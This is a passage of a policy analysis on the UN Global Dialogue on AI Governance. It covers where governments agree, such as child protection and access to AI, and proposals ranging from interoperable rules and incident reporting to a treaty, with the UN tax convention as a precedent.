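The split in the written submissions between governments that favoured capacity-building and other groups that favoured safety may be smaller than it seems. The consultation form completed by the OECD (2026) let respondents choose up to four of the resolution's seven subjects as priorities for urgent action, so nobody had to choose between safety and capacity-building. If 90% of governments chose capacity-building and 85% chose safety, for example, capacity-building would rank first even though at least 75% chose both. The ranking suggests that the groups differed in emphasis, but it does not show whether any of them would give up one goal for the other.

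The speeches are more revealing, because delegations chose their own words. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, the three scholars who wrote in EJIL: Talk!, conclude from them that a human rights approach to AI divides countries. They found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, the Group of 77 and China, or a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building. The Group of 77's statement did not mention dignity or freedom either. The scholars also do not expect basic governance principles to unite governments, because delegations said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

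Zach Lampell, a lawyer at the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), gives a more positive account. In ICNL's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), he describes a "remarkable degree of agreement" among leaders that AI should be human-centred, promote democratic principles and respect the rule of law. He adds that the AI systems in wide use do not yet match this vision. The two accounts can be reconciled, because governments can all endorse human-centred AI while disagreeing about whether a citizen should be able to challenge a state's use of it. The scholars' account is the better guide to a negotiation, because they identify which governments left out which commitments.

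The scholars do see common ground on universal access to AI technology, which includes governments' ability to set conditions for that access. This goal fits the UN's work on development and may suit both leading powers, since the United States offered in Geneva to share its technology and China wants countries to be free to choose their suppliers. As rival sellers, the two can easily agree that customers should have access, but they are less likely to agree on who pays. Participants at the 8 July meeting said that discussions of financing rarely lead to concrete outcomes.

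Aneja and Gupta object to the goal itself. They think the UN treats greater access to AI as desirable in itself and limited access as a deficit to overcome. That framing discourages people from asking who profits from the spread of "a brittle and risky technology" or whether AI works in a given development project.

A brief that the Scientific Panel published in November 2026 gives them some support. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises it as finding that access does not by itself ensure that a country benefits. AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A country could import a model that passed its safety tests in English but is less safe in the language its people speak. The Panel also found documented benefits from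 AI applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture, so the objection applies more strongly to indiscriminate access than to access in general. The Panel suggests developing tests with native speakers, which would serve both capacity-building and safety. The Co-Chairs partly acknowledged the objection when they called for "capacity, not access alone".

Governments come closest to real agreement on protecting children. The Co-Chairs singled it out in their summary, and Guterres told the opening ceremony that any future agreement must prioritise safety, especially for children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Governments that avoid the language of human rights also support protecting children, and it does not require rich countries to give away computing power. Every UN member except the United States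 has also ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so most governments would be applying duties they already have.

For the same reason, the Dialogue can take only modest credit for the agreement. 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), a joint statement issued for the Geneva session, says that there is no shortage of principles or guidance and that the challenge now is to act on them. Governments may also find it harder to agree once they discuss age checks or limits on how companies design chatbots.

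Still, child protection could provide the evidence that the legitimacy argument lacks. Inclusion has brought more countries into the discussion, but no government is known to have accepted an AI rule because the UN had discussed it. The 2027 common understandings may address the same issues as the G7's declaration on minors. If they do, and countries outside the G7 act on them after ignoring the G7's text, supporters will have a first sign that governments are more willing to follow rules they had a say in.

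## Proposals to strengthen the Dialogue, from shared standards to a treaty

Reformers generally accept that the Dialogue cannot make rules today, but disagree about how much this should change. Some want governments to make their existing AI rules compatible, which needs no new powers, while others want a treaty. The table orders the proposals by how far they would bind states.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Does resolution 79/325 allow it? |
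|---|---|---|
| Connect existing AI rules and forums | The governments and organisations that take part | Yes, under paragraph 4 |
| Improve how the Dialogue works | The Co-Chairs for the agenda, the General Assembly for permanent staff or a budget | Partly |
| Negotiate an outcome | Governments in consultations, and the Assembly for a formal text | Only common understandings |
| Create legal duties | The Assembly to open treaty talks, then each state that joins | No, the Assembly would need to decide it anew |

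### Connecting what already exists

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes an approach proposed in Geneva, the "Dialogue of Dialogues". The UN would link and coordinate the work of smaller coalitions, such as countries that pool their computing power or regulators that want a common way to detect deepfakes, without regulating anything itself. The OECD also wants the Dialogue to build on existing efforts, several of which are its own.

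Costa Rica suggested a target in Geneva: "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House lists five components:

- shared terminology;
- comparable risk classifications, so that a regulator can tell how another country's "high risk" relates to its own;
- consistent documentation of AI systems;
- incident reports that authorities in different countries can exchange;
- methods for evaluating AI systems in many languages.

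A small developer could then avoid paying for a separate certification in each country. Governments that want this can start without waiting for the United States or China.

Chatham House calls these measures technical and not overtly political. That is true of terminology but less so of risk classifications. In the EU, a high-risk label brings legal duties, so a discussion of which systems are comparable can easily become an argument about which companies should have those duties.

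The main objection is that the approach would have the least effect on the countries that build the most advanced AI. Chatham House concedes that the approach cannot constrain the United States or China, and warns that clumsy coordination could cause more fragmentation. The Center on International Cooperation also expects some resistance from those invested in other initiatives, such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, who may see the UN as a competitor. The Center would therefore leave technical standards to the existing standards bodies and limit the UN to setting a minimum baseline for documentation and providing templates for countries that want to recognise each other's assessments.

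### Improving how the Dialogue works

Seven subjects are a lot to cover in two days. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting on AI diplomacy agreed that the Dialogue's agenda must be "selective and phased". In November, de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation suggested that the new Co-Chairs use the Scientific Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for their consultations and the structure of the New York session. They could, for example, take the Panel's finding that AI safety protections are weaker in some languages and ask governments who should pay for better tests. The Co-Chairs could do this without anyone's permission because they already choose the main topics.

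The risk is mostly to the Panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes a "fragile equilibrium" in which governments need assessments that take account of political realities and scientists need freedom from political influence. If the Panel's briefs decided what ministers discuss, governments would have more reason to lobby over which briefs it writes.

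Several groups want the Dialogue to work throughout the year:

- Aneja and Gupta propose a hub-and-spoke model, in which regional meetings recur and have the mandate and money to shape the Dialogue's priorities.
- Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, ask for a limited set of workstreams with named leaders and a reporting cycle. One would deal permanently with catastrophic risks and could commission independent technical assessments.
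- The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants a working track for each theme, with one deliverable per cycle. CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also proposes a permanent secretariat with technical skills and yearly national reports, modelled on the UN review in which governments examine each other's human rights records.
- The five civil society coalitions that reported through the Global Network Initiative want a working group on authentic content and reliable information, with specific deliverables before the New York session.

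Resolution 79/325 neither provides for nor forbids working groups, so the Co-Chairs could probably set up informal ones. A permanent secretariat or UN-funded regional hubs would need a new decision by the General Assembly, which told the Secretary-General to manage within existing resources.

Another objection, besides money, is the demand on diplomats' time. A small country's UN mission may have only a few diplomats to cover every subject. If it had to follow seven tracks, better-staffed countries would write most of the texts, and the Dialogue would lose some of the inclusiveness that justifies it. The short list that Bąk and colleagues favour looks more workable than a track for every theme. Any of these plans will also depend on the next Secretary-General, who takes office in January 2027 and, as Chatham House points out, could not abolish the Dialogue but might give it a lower priority.

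### Negotiating an outcome

The common understandings of 2027 will be governments' first chance to agree on substance. Child protection is an obvious candidate because they are closest to agreement on it. A more ambitious candidate is a set of common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods to verify them, which a session co-chair recalled Guterres had called for, according to the United Nations transcript.

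A list of such areas would satisfy paragraph 8 but be of little use unless governments attached tasks to it. A statement such as "Protecting children is a priority" commits nobody to anything. Governments could instead agree to ask AI companies how they test products that children use, and invite the Panel to compare the answers by a certain date. The agreement would not be binding, but people could check whether this had happened. The resolution contains no voting rule for these consultations, and the Co-Chairs will presumably seek consensus.

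In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation proposed a much larger text, a Global AI Governance Roadmap. It would consist of a short introduction, commitments under three pillars, and six annexes:

- Managing AI risks: a common framework for testing the most advanced models, and a declaration on information integrity that covers synthetic media and elections.
- Distributing AI rewards: a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, supported by a voluntary fund, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
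- Aligning AI rules: a mechanism for interoperability, and a paper with options for dividing the work among international bodies.

The procedure would take 24 months. In the first six months, governments would hold consultations, map existing initiatives, and endorse the list of annexes. Over the next year, thematic roundtables would develop the content using technical briefs from the Panel. In the last six months, negotiators would produce a first draft, revise it after regional consultations, and send the final text to the General Assembly.

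This timetable has already slipped. The 24 months, counted from the paper's publication, end in January 2028, and Oweke expects the Compact review between October 2027 and August 2028. But the four areas of convergence from Geneva include no endorsement of any annexes. If the new Co-Chairs had restarted the procedure when they were appointed in October 2026, it would end in October 2028, after the review window closes.

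It is also unclear how binding the Roadmap would be. The Center describes the annexes as "frameworks rather than binding obligations", yet it wants the declaration on information integrity to set "enforceable expectations" for platforms and states, without explaining who would enforce them. Governments would also need a new mandate to negotiate the Roadmap, because paragraph 8 covers only common understandings. The main objection is that governments already turned down something smaller in 2025, when they removed a planned resolution and then a planned declaration from that paragraph.

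CFG suggests that the General Assembly could adopt resolutions on shared standards by vote, so that governments opposed to an agreement could not block it. The Assembly decides by a majority of the states voting, or by two-thirds on important questions, and no state has a veto. Other members can therefore outvote the United States, as they did in the vote on the Panel's members. A majority can also decide what the UN does, for example by creating a body or asking an office to write a report. But the Assembly's resolutions on how states should regulate AI are only recommendations, even for the states that voted in favour.

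### Creating duties

Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented. For the documented harms, they want governments and the leading AI companies to face mandatory disclosures, accountability requirements and "enforceable red lines". CFG would require developers to submit data on the capabilities and autonomy of their systems, much as companies file financial reports.

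The civil society coalitions asked the Co-Chairs to call for bans or moratoria in their summary, with an illustrative list of AI uses:

- biometric mass surveillance;
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- systems that enable lethal force;
- targeting decisions without meaningful human control;
- systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

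They argue that the list would mostly restate what international law already requires. But the items on lethal force and targeting conflict with the Dialogue's civilian mandate. Mass surveillance is within the mandate, but some of the governments that would have to agree to ban it practise it themselves.

The Dialogue cannot create any of these duties itself. National law is a quicker route, and Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue give regulators practical tools, such as model disclosure requirements and public procurement standards. A ministry buying an AI system can require safety documents in the contract without a treaty. This works best for governments with large budgets, though several smaller ones could make the same demand together.

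A treaty would create duties between states. Oweke lists opening talks on an international legal instrument as one option at the Compact review. Governments could also renew the Dialogue and the Panel, give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, or decide that both bodies are ineffective and close them. CFG proposes that the Dialogue help extend an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, to more countries. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and has signatories from outside the Council. Using it would save years of drafting, but countries that had no part in writing it might object to joining.

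### Following one proposal through: common incident reporting

Incident reporting appears in both Costa Rica's modest list and Aneja and Gupta's demands for enforcement, so it shows how the same idea changes as it becomes more binding. For example, developers could be required to tell a national authority when an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did, and authorities in different countries could use the same reporting form.

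There is a practical need for this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage, so part of the rise may reflect more press attention, and incidents that companies keep to themselves are not counted. The politics are also relatively favourable, given the recent US–China deal on AI incidents.

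In the consultations around the May 2027 session, the Co-Chairs could propose making a shared definition of a serious incident a priority. If the consultations work by consensus, a single government can block the proposal, but it is more likely to dilute the wording, for example by replacing "report serious incidents" with "exchange experiences on a voluntary basis, as appropriate". If the proposal fails, the Co-Chairs can still mention it in their own summary, where it will carry less weight.

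At the Compact review, the Assembly could recommend a common form for reporting incidents and ask a UN office to keep a register of them. A government that objected could call a vote and be outvoted, but neither it nor anyone else would have to use the form. The recommendation could still have an effect if national regulators copied the form into their own laws, which would bind companies.

The Assembly would have to set up a committee to negotiate a treaty, which it can do by majority vote. Governments that oppose the treaty would then have many chances to weaken the text. They could push for a national security exception, for each country to decide what "serious" means, or for sharing reports abroad to be optional.

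Finally, a treaty binds only the states that join it, usually after approval at home, which in the United States normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If the United States stayed out, it would have no duty to make American developers report. Member states could still demand reports from any company that sells AI in their markets. That would cover many failures of products in use, but it would be harder to apply to a breach during testing, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, because the company holds the evidence and the system may not be on sale anywhere.

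### The precedent of the UN tax convention

Governments are already testing whether a UN majority can write a treaty over American opposition. The African Group of 54 states, led by Nigeria, began the process in 2022, according to Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*. The General Assembly adopted the terms for the talks by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions, as the tax news service Regfollower reports. (Bajpai's figure of eight opponents matches an earlier committee vote.)

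The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025. Regfollower quotes its representative calling the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach", language close to what Washington later used about the Dialogue and the Panel. In its *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025), the U.S. Mission to the United Nations objected to the move away from consensus and announced that the United States would reject and oppose the outcome.

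The talks went on without it. Five European countries proposed that the committee decide only by consensus, but lost the vote 98 to 42, with 10 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The committee's adopted rules let a simple majority approve the convention and a two-thirds majority approve its protocols, as Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* explains. However, ICTD's *A decision on decision making and no disputes on dispute resolution* notes that several non-African members of the Group of 77 developing countries pushed for a compromise, so the convention's leading supporters cannot count on even a simple majority.

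Negotiators are now holding their sixth session, in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026. Three more sessions are to follow before the text goes to the Assembly in September 2027. The latest draft, of 16 November, leaves several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

Much of the dilution of the UN tax convention has come from countries that stayed in the negotiations. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that when a session leader said in August that a majority vote would decide the protocol on cross-border services if consensus failed, some European delegates asked for the right to choose which provisions apply to their existing tax treaties. In Nairobi, the African Group wanted the draft to say that countries would "adopt" measures against harmful tax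 practices, not just "explore" them. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), which the campaign group Tax Justice Network updates during the talks. The EU also wants any obligation to modify existing commitments to apply only to states that explicitly agree.

Outside the UN, the United States secured a "side-by-side" arrangement at the OECD that exempts American multinationals from parts of the global minimum tax, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft* (2026). A government that rejects a UN treaty on AI could likewise make its own deals in smaller groups, as the United States already does through Pax Silica.

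A majority can start treaty talks and keep them going without the United States, but it can't easily stop the remaining participants from weakening the text. The tax convention is due nearly five years after the African Group's first resolution. If the Assembly launched AI treaty talks in September 2027, the same pace would produce a text in mid-2032, which states would still have to ratify.

An AI treaty might be harder still. In the tax negotiations, the African Group had a clear goal of raising more revenue, and a country can tax sales on its own territory even if the United States objects. The developing countries whose votes an AI treaty would need have put capacity-building first, and companies in the United States and China hold much of the information that regulators would want. Governments will at least have a recent example to consult, since the tax convention is due to go before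 the same session of the Assembly that will review the Compact.
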